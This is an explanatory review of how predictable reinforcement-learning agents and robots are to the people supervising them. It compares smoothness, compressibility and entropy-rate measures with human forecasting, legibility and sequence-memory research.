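# How Predictable Learned Agents' Actions Are to the People Watching Them

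## What does it mean for a person to predict an agent's actions?

Learned agents are robots, vehicles and computer programs whose behaviour comes from machine learning instead of a programmer's step-by-step instructions. People work beside them, ride in them and supervise them, all of which goes better when people know what the agent is about to do. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of behaviour that might make an agent easier to follow, such as smoothness, which is how little the action changes from one moment to the next, and compressibility, which is how far a program can shorten the record of what the agent did. These properties are attractive because a computer can calculate them without involving any people, but that is also a reason for care, since prediction is something an observer does.

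### How reinforcement learning produces behaviour

Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, and today it is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward along its trajectories. *Part 1* of OpenAI's teaching text on the subject calls this total the return.

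*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) uses a maze in which the agent loses 0.04 for every move, loses 1 for hitting a wall and gains 1 for reaching the goal. None of these rewards depends on a person who might be watching. If the maze were an open room of five squares by five, with the start and goal in opposite corners, the shortest route would take eight moves, and all 70 routes of that length would earn the same reward. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a robot trained this way has "no incentive" to follow trajectories that are easy to predict.

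Many training methods go further and pay the agent for being random. They add a bonus for entropy, a measure of spread that is highest when the policy gives every action the same probability. The objective then becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, $H$ is the entropy of the policy $\pi$ in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. Williams and Peng introduced the idea in 1991. According to *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016), they did so because training on reward alone tends to get stuck on a mediocre solution before the agent has tried enough alternatives. A larger $\alpha$ gives a more random policy. Where several actions look equally good, as *Policy Optimization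 Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) explains, the policy divides its probability equally among them instead of settling on one. In the open room that means a coin toss at most squares.

An agent trained with an entropy bonus does not necessarily act randomly when it is evaluated. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2019 paper on these methods, observes that many researchers train a random policy and then evaluate its deterministic version, which takes a single fixed action in each state. Such an agent may still be hard to predict. Lepers and colleagues point out that algorithms in practice often break ties by a built-in order, such as up before right. A newcomer who does not know the order has to guess which of the tied actions the agent will take.

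### Forecasting, noticing and stepping in

An observer forecasts an agent's actions when she says what it will do before it does it. For a supervisor, the most important sense of predictability is how accurately a person can make these forecasts. Lepers and colleagues score this by the expected number of wrong guesses along the agent's route, where the observer picks the action she thinks most likely in each state and breaks ties at random.

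In the open room, an observer who knows the goal and expects a shortest route can still guess wrong wherever two moves are equally sensible. An agent that runs along the wall passes four such squares before it reaches a corner with only one sensible move, so she should expect two wrong guesses. An agent that zigzags down the diagonal passes seven, so she should expect 3.5. Both agents take eight moves and earn the same reward. These figures use a formula in place of a real observer, and they depend heavily on which formula is used. If she instead expects the agent to keep going straight whenever that is sensible, the expected number of wrong guesses becomes 0.5 along the wall and 6.5 on the diagonal.

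People may also misjudge how well they can predict an agent's actions. Lepers and colleagues draw on work by Schadenberg and colleagues, who watched people's reactions to a social robot and distinguished how well participants predicted its behaviour from how predictable they felt it was. The two did not always agree, so a questionnaire about predictability cannot replace a test of how well people predict.

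An observer can more easily notice that an agent has departed from its usual pattern than predict what it will do. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a floor manager watching an office robot that, as far as she knows, fetches either coffee or mail. In the example, she weighs those two explanations against a third, that she does not understand the robot or that it has broken down. Under the third explanation, every behaviour is equally likely, as if the robot moved at random. She gives it little weight at first, but more when the robot does something that neither errand explains. If she starts by giving it a 5% chance and then sees a path 50 times more likely from a random robot than from a working one, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to about 72%.

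A person can find a robot's actions unsurprising without being able to predict them. If a robot's path suits a coffee errand and a mail errand equally well, it will not surprise her, but she cannot say where the robot is going. A person may also have learned a robot's odd habit well enough to predict it every time and still think it odd.

Stepping in, or correction, is an action the observer takes, such as pressing stop, taking the controls or pushing the arm aside. Corrections are an imperfect measure of surprise, since a person may stop a robot precisely because she foresaw what it was going to do. She may also let surprising motions pass if she has grown complacent, meaning that she checks less because the system has always seemed dependable. Both problems affect a method proposed by Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They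 would first fit a statistical model to motions that people demonstrate for a task, treating those as what people expect, and then reduce the probability of any motion that people tend to interrupt. This is practical, because interruptions are easier to record than full demonstrations, but the model will count the motions a complacent person lets pass as expected. Pagliarani and colleagues call the resulting numbers proxies and say they should be checked against how accurately people anticipate the robot.

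### Predictable, legible and explicable motion

The standard definitions come from robotics. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that predictability and legibility, which engineers had tended to treat as the same property, are different and can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion. They compared this to handwriting, since people make some effort to write legibly for others but use their habitual hand in a diary.

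Their example is a robot arm reaching for one of two objects, a green one on the right and a red one next to it on the left. The arm's goal is the green one. If the arm reaches straight for it, it does what anyone who knew the goal would expect, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which object it is heading for. If it swings out to the right first, away from the red object, the goal becomes clear early, but nobody would have predicted that path.

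Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, quantify predictability and legibility. They assume that the observer expects efficient motion, and score the predictability of a path $\xi$ as $\exp(-C[\xi])$, where $C$ is the path's cost, in the simplest case its length. Each extra unit of length then lowers the score by the same factor. For legibility, the observer judges how efficient the motion so far would be for each possible goal. A goal becomes more probable when the hand has moved towards it and away from the others.

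Suppose the objects are 40 cm ahead of the hand, with the green one 10 cm to the right of its centre line and the red one 10 cm to the left, and each 10 cm of path has a cost of one unit. Before the hand moves, the observer gives each object a probability of 50%. Halfway along the direct path to the green object, the hand is 20 cm forward and 5 cm to the right. The red object is then only 4.4 cm further away than the green one, and the observer gives green 61%. If the hand instead swings out so that it is 20 cm to the right at the same forward distance, the red object is 13.7 cm further away than the green one, and the observer gives green 80%. The swing lengthens the whole path from 41 cm to 51 cm, which reduces the predictability score to 39% of its value for the direct reach.

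If the arm swings 40 cm to the right, the probability of green rises only to 86% and the predictability score falls to 2% of the direct path's. By the formula this is still an improvement in legibility. But in studies with novices, Dragan and Srinivasa found that while some unpredictability often helps to convey intent, past a threshold it confuses people and lowers their confidence in what the robot is doing. The observer in the formula considers just two goals, whereas a person who sees an arm veer far to the side may start to wonder about a third, or about a fault. When Sreedharan and colleagues' added explanation, "I do not understand this robot", is included in the model, motion that had been legible can likewise stop being so.

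The conflict depends on how ambiguous the goal is. With a single object on the table, the expected path also reveals the goal, which is presumably why engineers so often assumed that one property followed from the other. With more objects, the expected path can leave the goal much less clear. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot infers what its human partner wants and helps achieve it. In a two-dimensional simulation with ordinary motion, participants correctly identified the robot's inferred goal in 54 of 100 trials. Exaggerated motion raised that to 96 trials at a medium setting and 99 at a strong one. These figures measure how often people recognized the goal, and people might do quite differently if asked to forecast the path.

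Both definitions also apply to agents that do not move arms. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025), an agent in a grid must collect one particular apple among several. The optimal policy takes the shortest path, which passes close to other apples and does nothing to help an observer see which one the agent is after. The legible sequence keeps as far from the other apples as it can. Because an agent may have no single target, *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) calls behaviour legible when it helps the observer distinguish the agent's actual policy from the others she has in mind.

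A third term, explicability, describes how close an agent's plan comes to the plan that the observer expects for a known goal. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) tried to learn this distance from people's labels in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*. The 2013 definition of predictability comes close to explicability, but later authors usually reserve "predictable" for behaviour whose continuation an observer can guess. An explicable plan can then be unpredictable, because several plans may be equally reasonable, as Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) show in *Explicability?*. For example, all 70 shortest routes through the open room are explicable, but the observer still has to guess which one the agent will take.

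### From a property of the actions to a safety outcome

The argument for smooth or regular agents as a safety measure is that a measured property of the action sequence, such as smoothness, makes the actions easier for a person to forecast, that better forecasts help the person supervise the agent, and that better supervision makes the outcome safer. Each of these steps can fail, but evidence about one factor, such as smoothness, is often offered as evidence about the next, such as how well people forecast.

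How well a person can predict an agent depends on the person as well as on the agent's measured predictability. Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure predictability by entropy rate, roughly the average uncertainty per step about what comes next, and specify that they mean predictability for standard inference algorithms. An agent that repeats one fixed trajectory leaves no uncertainty for an algorithm that has seen the past data, but a person may have seen that trajectory only twice, or never. In a study of familiarisation, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people became significantly better at predicting a robot's motion after watching it, but the improvement depended on how natural the motion was. So people could predict one robot better than another even if both were equally repeatable.

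Being able to predict an agent's actions is not enough to supervise it well. The supervisor must also pay attention, know which of the foreseeable actions are bad, and have time to act. Pagliarani and colleagues hold that a robot that needs continuous monitoring is not trustworthy even if it is safe and does its task, which suggests that part of the point of predictable behaviour is to let people watch less. Whether people who watch less still catch the rare failure is an empirical question. A supervisor can also succeed without forecasting, by noticing faults as they occur, if they look different from normal behaviour.

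Supervision does not necessarily reduce accidents, because a correction may come too late or make things worse. An agent may also cause harm in a foreseeable way. Pagliarani and colleagues write that predictable behaviour "can coexist with harmful contact", and they score safety separately, without including what anyone expected. For example, they use the margin $1 - F/F_{\max}$, where $F$ is the force of a contact and $F_{\max}$ is the maximum allowable force for that person and setting.

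Smoother actions could also lower the accident rate without helping people nearby predict the agent, because a controller that avoids abrupt changes may hit things less hard. An experiment that records only the smoothness of the actions and the number of collisions cannot distinguish this explanation from better prediction. Researchers would also have to ask observers what they think the agent will do next and compare their answers with what it does.

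## How are smoothness, compressibility and regularity measured?

Smoothness depends on how much the action changes at each step. Regularity, of which compressibility is one measure, depends on how much the earlier actions narrow down the next one. A sequence can do well on one and badly on the other, because large changes can be predictable and small ones unpredictable.

### Differences between successive actions

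The simplest measure of smoothness is the mean change,

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The bars stand for the length of a vector, because an action often has several parts, such as one command for each joint. The result has the same unit as the action. If an action combines a steering angle in degrees with a throttle setting between 0 and 1, the steering will account for nearly all of the total unless someone rescales the two.

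A steady turn of the wheel raises the mean change, even though most people would call it smooth. The second difference, $a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}$, avoids this because it measures how much the change itself changes, which is zero for a steady turn. If the action is a position, the third difference, $a_t - 3a_{t-1} + 3a_{t-2} - a_{t-3}$, corresponds to jerk, the rate of change of acceleration.

Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalize the squared length of each of the three differences during training, and report smoothness as the standard deviation of the third difference over a run. Squaring gives large jumps more weight, so one change of 1 counts as much as a hundred changes of 0.1. The standard deviation measures spread around the average, so a constant nonzero third difference would score zero, the best possible score,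 although a bounded action could not sustain this for long.

None of these measures detects patterns. A command that jumps back and forth by the same amount at every step scores worse than one that makes the same jump only at random steps, because the random one jumps less often.

### Jerk and frequency measures

Researchers who study how people move, for example after a stroke, have to compare movements of different sizes and durations. Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015), in *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, reject plain averages of jerk for this purpose because their values have a unit and so change with the size and speed of the movement. The only jerk measures they accept are dimensionless jerk and its logarithm. The logarithm is

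$$\mathrm{LDLJ} = -\ln\left(\frac{T^3}{v_{\text{peak}}^2}\int_0^T |j(t)|^2\,dt\right)$$

where $T$ is now the duration, $j$ is the jerk and $v_{\text{peak}}$ is the highest speed. The score has no unit, and values closer to zero mean smoother movement. The reach from rest to rest with the least total squared jerk scores about −5.3.

Balasubramanian and colleagues print the duration to the fifth power, but with peak speed in the denominator, the units cancel only with the third power. (The fifth power belongs with the distance covered.) *ODEAction* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which uses the measure without its minus sign to evaluate robot arms, also prints the fifth power. If someone computes the formula as printed, the same motion at half the speed scores worse by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. The two methods that *ODEAction* compares on EBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, differ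 by 1.65 on average, so a difference in how long the methods take could account for much of such a gap.

Spectral arc length starts from the speed of the movement. A Fourier transform breaks the record of speed down into oscillations of different frequencies, and the measure is

$$\mathrm{SPARC} = -\int_0^{\omega_c}\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d\hat V}{d\omega}\right)^2}\,d\omega, \qquad \hat V(\omega) = \frac{|V(\omega)|}{|V(0)|}$$

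where $|V(\omega)|$ is the strength of the oscillation at frequency $\omega$. In words, one draws the curve of strength against frequency, scales it to a height and width of one, and measures how long the line is. A simple reach has a single hump of speed, and its curve falls away once. Hesitations and repeated corrections add bumps, which make the line longer. The cut-off $\omega_c$ is the highest frequency at which the curve is still above a threshold, up to a fixed limit. *Older Adult Movement Assessment Through Rehabilitation Software for Upper Limb Exoskeleton*, for example, sets the threshold at 0.05 and the limit at 20 Hz. A line that falls from 1 to 0.05 over a width of 1 is at least 1.4 long, so −1.4 is about the best score that a movement can get with that threshold.

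This score also has no unit. *Novel Platform for Quantitative Assessment of Functional Object Interactions After Stroke* prefers it to mean squared jerk because it does not depend on the movement's duration or size, whereas mean squared jerk gave inconsistent results for stroke patients. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that spectral arc length is robust to measurement noise, unlike log dimensionless jerk. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, reaches the same conclusion about robots, but the evidence it cites comes from the arm movements of stroke patients.

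When Wang and colleagues apply spectral arc length to a robot's commands, they take the speed to be the length of the difference between successive actions, which discards the direction of the change. A command that alternates between +1 and −1 therefore gets the same score as one that moves steadily in one direction by 2 at every step, because both have a constant speed of 2.

The measure most specific to learned controllers comes from Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers had previously looked for tall peaks at high frequencies in the control signal. Mysore and colleagues found that neural networks often produce signals without distinct peaks, with some activity spread across all frequencies, so they add up the whole spectrum:

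$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the amplitude of the action signal at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies and $f_s$ is the number of actions per second. Lower values mean smoother actions. Each oscillation counts in proportion to its amplitude and frequency, so a tremor of amplitude 0.1 at 20 Hz adds as much as a swing of amplitude 1 at 2 Hz. The sum does not measure when the oscillations happen or whether they are regular.

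Mysore and colleagues warn that scores from different problems may not be comparable, but scores for the same problem may not be comparable either. For swinging up and balancing a simulated pendulum, they report a score of 0.0093 with the training algorithm soft actor-critic. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score and algorithm on a later version of the task and reports 0.98. That is about 100 times as high, although the agents earned similar rewards. For landing a simulated spacecraft the ratio is about 50, so no fixed factor converts one paper's scores to the other's. In *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing* (2022), the steering of a small car scores 93 before smoothing and 20 after.

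The formula allows such gaps because it does not specify the unit of the action or how to scale the amplitudes, which grow with the length of the recording in a standard Fourier routine. A score means very little on its own, but the ratio between two scores from the same experiment, such as the fall from 93 to 20, is informative.

### Uncertainty in bits

Measures of regularity mostly come from information theory, in which the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The entropy of single actions is

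$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of steps on which the agent takes action $a$. This is the same formula as in the entropy bonus, but the bonus concerns the spread of actions in one state, whereas this entropy covers a whole run. A policy that always does the same thing in the same state has zero entropy in each state and can still have a high entropy over a run, because it passes through many states.

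The entropy of single actions does not depend on their order or on how far apart their values are. An agent that outputs +1 for 500 steps and then −1 for 500 steps has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an agent that picks +1 or −1 by coin toss at every step. An agent that chooses equally often between 0.50 and 0.51 also has an entropy of 1 bit.

The entropy rate takes the order into account. It is the uncertainty of the whole sequence divided by its length, for a sequence that goes on for ever:

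$$h = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,H(A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_T)$$

The entropy rate measures, in bits per step, how uncertain an ideal observer is about the next step when that observer knows the process that generates the sequence and remembers everything so far. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues apply the entropy rate to states instead of actions. They train a model $f$ to predict the next state $x_{t+1}$ from the current state $x_t$ and action $u_t$, then average the logarithm of its squared error, $\log\,(f(x_t,u_t) - x_{t+1})^2$, over a run. This average can be negative when the states vary continuously. In a simulated motorway task, an ordinary agent scored −0.88 and an agent trained for predictability scored −1.51. The scores rank the agents, but they are not counts of bits and would change if distances were measured in centimetres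 instead of metres.

A more serious difference between the model and an observer is that the model receives the action as an input. When the agent in the open room tosses a coin between two equally good moves, the next square is certain once the move is known, so the model makes no error and the estimate gives the lowest possible uncertainty, even though an observer still has to guess the move. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the quantity they estimate a surrogate, and prove that it never exceeds the true entropy rate and equals it when the policy is deterministic.

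Another approach is to train a program to predict the actions and to see how well it does. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which estimates the probability $\phi$ of the next action from the last $\tau$ actions. The measure is

$$-\log_2 \phi(a_t \mid a_{t-\tau}, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

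which is 1 bit if the model gave the action a probability of one half and 3 bits if it gave it one eighth. For actions from a fixed list, the average over a long run is at least the entropy rate, and the excess shows how far the model falls short of an ideal observer. For continuous actions the model gives a probability density instead of a probability, and the measure can again be negative.

The result therefore depends on both the model and the agent. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough model could learn to predict complex sequences, which would make complex behaviour look simple. They suggest adding a penalty for the model's size. Their model also uses only past actions as input. An agent that stops whenever a light turns red may therefore seem erratic by this measure, though anyone who can see the light could easily predict its stops.

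Mutual information measures how much the actions depend on the situation:

$$I(s;a) = H(a) - H(a \mid s)$$

The mutual information between states and actions is the entropy of the actions minus the entropy that remains when one knows the state. An agent that outputs +1 when a light is on and −1 when it is off, where the light is on half the time, has a mutual information of 1 bit. An agent that ignores the light and tosses a coin has a mutual information of zero, yet its actions are completely unpredictable. Low mutual information is therefore a sign of predictability only if the policy has little randomness of its own.

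Saanum and colleagues estimate the mutual information between states and actions by sorting the actions of 50 runs into bins and computing the entropy of the bins. For a deterministic policy, the state fully determines the action, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the actions. For stochastic policies, they subtract the entropy that remains once the state is known, which they estimate by drawing 1,000 actions in every state. With 100 equal bins for a single command, the estimate cannot exceed 6.6 bits, and finer bins would raise that limit.

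### How a compression program measures regularity

Lossless compression shortens a file in a way that lets a program rebuild the original exactly. It works only if the data contain some regularity, so the length of the compressed file is a rough measure of how regular the data are. Saanum and colleagues use LZ4, a fast general-purpose compression program. Its advantage over a learned model is that it needs no training and stays the same throughout the experiment.

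LZ4 reads the data from start to finish and keeps the most recent part in a window. When the next stretch of data matches something in the window, LZ4 replaces that stretch with a reference that gives its length and the distance back to the earlier copy. It copies unmatched data to the output unchanged.

Suppose a walking robot repeats a cycle of four commands, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.50, a hundred times. LZ4 writes the first four commands in full and can then replace the other 396 with a single instruction to copy 396 commands, starting four places back. The copy can extend beyond the original four commands because each copied command becomes the source for the one four places later. A thousand cycles would take hardly more space than a hundred.

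To score a single action, Saanum and colleagues compress the recent actions with and without it. The cost of the action is the difference,

$$\mathrm{len}\big(g(a_{t-\tau}, \ldots, a_t)\big) - \mathrm{len}\big(g(a_{t-\tau}, \ldots, a_{t-1})\big)$$

where $g$ is the compression program and $\mathrm{len}$ is the length of its output. They describe this as a number of extra bits, although their code takes the length of the compressed data, which comes in whole bytes of eight bits. Many actions in a regular sequence therefore cost nothing, and then one costs a byte or more.

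The same calculation can produce forecasts, since a program can try each possible next action and favour those that add the fewest bits to the compressed sequence. In one test, Saanum and colleagues let trained agents choose the first 15 actions of a run and then generated the rest this way, with no further information about the state. On tasks with a rhythmic solution, such as making a simulated cheetah run, these actions earned nearly as much reward as those of the trained transformer. So compressibility corresponds to predictability for a program, at least when the behaviour is periodic.

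LZ4 needs rounded actions because it only finds exact repeats, and a neural network that outputs 0.50317 in one cycle may output 0.50318 in the next. Saanum and colleagues multiply each action by 100 and round down, so both outputs become 50. Actions between −1 and 1 then take about 200 different values.

The position of the rounding boundaries can affect measured compressibility as much as the agent's behaviour does. Suppose a command that should be constant varies by up to 0.002 in either direction. If it is centred on 0.505, every value rounds down to 50 and LZ4 receives a constant sequence. If it is centred on 0.500, the values round down to 49 or 50 more or less at random, and the sequence is harder to compress.

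The coarseness of the rounding can also change agents' scores and how they rank against each other. If an agent's commands vary continuously at random, a grid ten times as fine adds about 3.3 bits to the uncertainty of each command. On a grid that rounds everything from 0 up to 1 down to 0, a command that starts at 0.5 and moves randomly up or down by 0.1 at each step would look constant for its first 30 steps on average. A command chosen by coin toss between +1 and −1 at each step would look the same on this grid as on a finer one.

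LZ4 also misses regularities that are not repeats. A command that rises by 0.01 at every step never takes the same rounded value twice, so LZ4 has nothing to copy, even though a one-line rule gives every future value. Saanum and colleagues' code joins the commands for all joints into one list, so a single erratic joint interrupts the repeats of all the others.

### Four sequences compared

Four artificial sequences show how the measures disagree: a constant, an alternation between +1 and −1, a random walk that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 0.1 at each step on a coin toss, and a series of coin tosses between +1 and −1. The figures in the table follow from the formulas, with the action treated as a position, one step as the unit of time, and third differences in place of jerk.

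| Sequence | Mean change | Mean size of second difference | Log dimensionless jerk over 100 steps | Entropy of single actions (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Strict alternation, +1 and −1 | 2 | 4 | −21.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random walk in steps of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −20.2 | 4.4 at step 100, and rising | 1 |
| Coin tosses, +1 or −1 | about 1 | about 2 | −20.0 | 1 | 1 |

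Strict alternation is regular because every action after the first is predictable, but it has the largest mean change of the four, so it is not smooth. The random walk is smooth in that its steps are small, but it is not regular, because an ideal observer is exactly as uncertain about its next step as about a coin toss.

Which of the two is easier to predict depends on what the observer needs to know. An observer who expects the random walk to stay where it is will be wrong by only 0.1 at each step. If she expects the same of the alternating command, she will be wrong by 2 at each step until she notices the pattern, and then she will always be right. For someone who only wants to keep clear of a robot arm, the random walk may be predictable enough. Entropy cannot reflect this, because it does not depend on the size of the errors.

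This disagreement also occurs in trained agents. When Saanum and colleagues rewarded agents for actions that the transformer could predict, the agents held some joints at a constant value and drove others back and forth between two extremes. This is close to bang-bang control, in which the command is always at one limit or the other. An engineer who judged those joints by their mean change would conclude that the training had failed.

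The measures of smoothness also give conflicting results. Log dimensionless jerk rates the random walk as slightly less smooth than the coin tosses. It divides by peak speed, so the score depends on the shape of a motion and not its size, and a random walk is jagged at the scale of single steps. Spectral arc length, computed from the size of each change, gives the random walk the same score as strict alternation, since both move at a constant speed. The constant sequence has no score on either measure, because both formulas divide by speed and its speed is zero. Both measures were made for movements, so they can't score a robot that stands still, even though it is perfectly smooth in the ordinary sense.

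Measures of regularity differ in a similar way. The random walk and the coin tosses have the same entropy rate, but LZ4 will usually compress the coin tosses better. It can reuse an earlier stretch of coin tosses if the run of heads and tails matches, but it can reuse an earlier stretch of the walk only if that stretch also started from the same value. Compressing the steps of the walk instead of its values would remove the difference.

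Even random coin tosses compress well when the compressed size is compared with the size of the original file. The next ten or so tosses usually match a run somewhere in the previous 1,000. If the file stores each toss as a four-byte number, ten tosses take up 40 bytes, and LZ4 replaces them with a reference of a few bytes. Saanum and colleagues likewise show that sequences with only two values compress better than sequences of random numbers. A high compression ratio may therefore mean only that the agent uses few distinct actions. An observer then has fewer options to consider but may be no better at choosing between them.

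### Control frequency, noise and filtering

Differences between successive actions depend on how often the agent acts. If a command swings smoothly between −1 and 1 once a second, its third difference reaches about 0.24 at 10 commands per second but at most 0.00025 at 100, nearly a thousand times less. The penalties used by Ahmed and colleagues do not correct for this, so their values can be compared between agents that run at the same frequency, but not between a fast controller and a slow one.

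Dividing by the cube of the time step removes the dependence on frequency and gives the true jerk, which peaks at about 240 units per second cubed in both cases. The division also magnifies noise. If each recorded value has a random error of 0.001, the error in the jerk is about 4.5 at 10 commands per second and about 4,500 at 100, which is large enough to hide the signal.

Engineers therefore filter recordings before they compute jerk, and the choice of filter affects the result. A filter inside the controller can also greatly change the agent's smoothness score. Suppose the controller sends the motors the average of the last two commands instead of the latest one. Strict alternation between +1 and −1 becomes a constant 0. The coin tosses become a sequence of −1, 0 and 1 with a mean change of about 0.5, half of what it was. Their entropy rate is still 1 bit per step, because each new average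 adds exactly one new toss. The filter has made this agent smoother but no easier to forecast. It may also make the agent worse at its job, since filtering can greatly weaken a controller's response to a push or a stumble, as Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) point out in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*.

Entropy also depends on the length of a step. An agent that chooses between two actions by coin toss ten times a second produces 10 bits per second, and one that does so once a second produces 1, though both have an entropy rate of 1 bit per decision. In the experiments of Saanum and colleagues, each action was repeated for two, four or eight simulator steps, depending on the task, so one decision covers up to four times as much simulated time in some tasks as in others.

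### Actions, states and the policy behind them

Most of these measures describe actions, the commands that the policy sends. These include the mean change and the higher differences, the score of Mysore and colleagues, the entropy of single actions, the LZ4 cost and the likelihood under a sequence model. Log dimensionless jerk and spectral arc length originally described body movement, which is part of the state. The entropy rate can describe either actions or states, but the estimate by Jarne Ornia and colleagues describes states. Mutual information involves both.

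An observer usually sees the state rather than the actions. If a cart's motor alternates between speeding it up and slowing it down by one metre per second squared, a hundred times a second, the command sequence is as jagged as possible. But the cart's speed varies by only one centimetre per second, so someone watching would see it creep forward steadily. Conversely, a constant push on a pole balanced on its end is a perfectly smooth action, but a small disturbance determines which way the pole falls.

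Wang and colleagues compute their measures from the raw commands, before the robot's controller interpolates between them and the arm moves. They leave out the grippers, which open and close abruptly, and include only successful runs. On EBench the standard method succeeded in about 15% of attempts, so its smoothness scores cover a small, favourable share of its behaviour and exclude the failures, which would interest a supervisor more.

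Ahn and colleagues instead score the policy's average action in each state, leaving out the random variation that many policies add. This is appropriate if the agent will also run without that variation. Otherwise, the people around it will see rougher behaviour than the score indicates.

The score may also change when the agent moves from simulation to the real world, because real sensors are noisy. Ahn and colleagues added random errors to the sensor readings of a simulated one-legged hopping robot controlled by a policy trained with soft actor-critic. The same policy's smoothness score rose from 1.5 without errors to 2.2 with errors of up to 10% of each reading's normal spread, and to 2.6 with errors of up to 30%.

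To anticipate this, researchers measure how sensitive the policy is to its inputs. Xie and colleagues use the action Jacobian, a table of how much each part of the action changes when each part of the state changes slightly, and add up the squares of its entries:

$$\lVert J\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j}\right)^2$$

The unit of sensitivity is the square of the action's unit divided by the square of the state's unit. Sensitivity is a property of the policy at a given state, so it cannot be calculated from a recording of the actions alone. If it is small everywhere, the actions can change quickly only when the state or the sensor noise does. Its average over the states the agent visits can be misleading. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating fully on below 20 degrees and fully off above has a sensitivity of zero at every temperature except 20, where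 its action jumps between the two.

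## Do these measures track what people can predict?

The measures help a supervisor only if agents that score better are also easier for her to predict. Entropy rate comes closest to defining predictability, but it reflects how well an ideal observer, rather than a person, could predict an agent.

### The ideal observer and the person

Suppose an agent chooses its steps with a random-number generator, which in ordinary software is a fixed calculation. At each step the agent multiplies a stored number by 261, adds 377 and keeps the last three digits as the new number. It steps left if the new number is below 500 and right otherwise. If it starts from 123, the next numbers are 480, 657, 854, 271 and 108, so it steps left, right, right, left, left. An observer who knows the rule and the current number can forecast every step, and the entropy rate is zero. But a person who sees only the steps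 will predict them about as well as coin tosses.

If an agent picks its actions with a pseudorandom generator that repeats every 1,000 steps, someone who wrote down the first 1,000 actions could read the rest from her list. A compression program with a long enough window could use the repetition in much the same way. A recording of 100,000 steps would therefore compress very well, although people watching without such a list would find the agent no easier to follow. The generators in ordinary software take so long to repeat that even a compression program could not use the repetition.

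The entropy rate limits how accurately anyone can forecast an agent's actions from its past actions alone. With two possible actions and an entropy rate of 0.5 bits per step, no such forecaster can expect to be right more than 89% of the time. A particular person may be right 85% of the time or only 50%, so the entropy rate doesn't estimate any one person's accuracy. Someone who also sees what the agent responds to, such as a red light that makes it stop, can exceed the limit.

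People predict less accurately than the ideal observer because they usually do not know the rule, can remember only a few steps, and recognize some patterns far more easily than others. Psychologists have studied the last two limits with sequences much simpler than a robot's behaviour.

### Memory for sequences of two tones

In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) played people sequences of low and high tones at four tones a second. In their first experiment, 28 people listened to ten sequences of 16 tones. They heard each sequence eight times, then another 36 times. Half of those 36 repetitions contained one wrong tone, and people pressed a key when they noticed it. Two thirds of the wrong tones were a low tone in place of a high one or the reverse, and the rest were a third pitch.

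A fixed sequence that repeats forever has an entropy rate of zero, whatever its pattern. All ten sequences contained eight low and eight high tones, so the entropy of single tones was 1 bit in each. By both measures the sequences are equally regular, but people found some much harder than others. In the hardest, they caught only 41% of the swapped tones, even after hearing the correct version at least eight times. They caught 96% of the tones with the third pitch. Someone watching an agent might likewise notice an action it never normally takes but miss an ordinary action at the wrong moment.

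Smoothness does not explain the differences either. People did about equally well on four sequences made of equal runs of low and high tones, with runs of one, two, four or eight tones. The sequence with runs of one tone changes 15 times per playing and the sequence with runs of eight changes once, so their mean change differs by a factor of 15.

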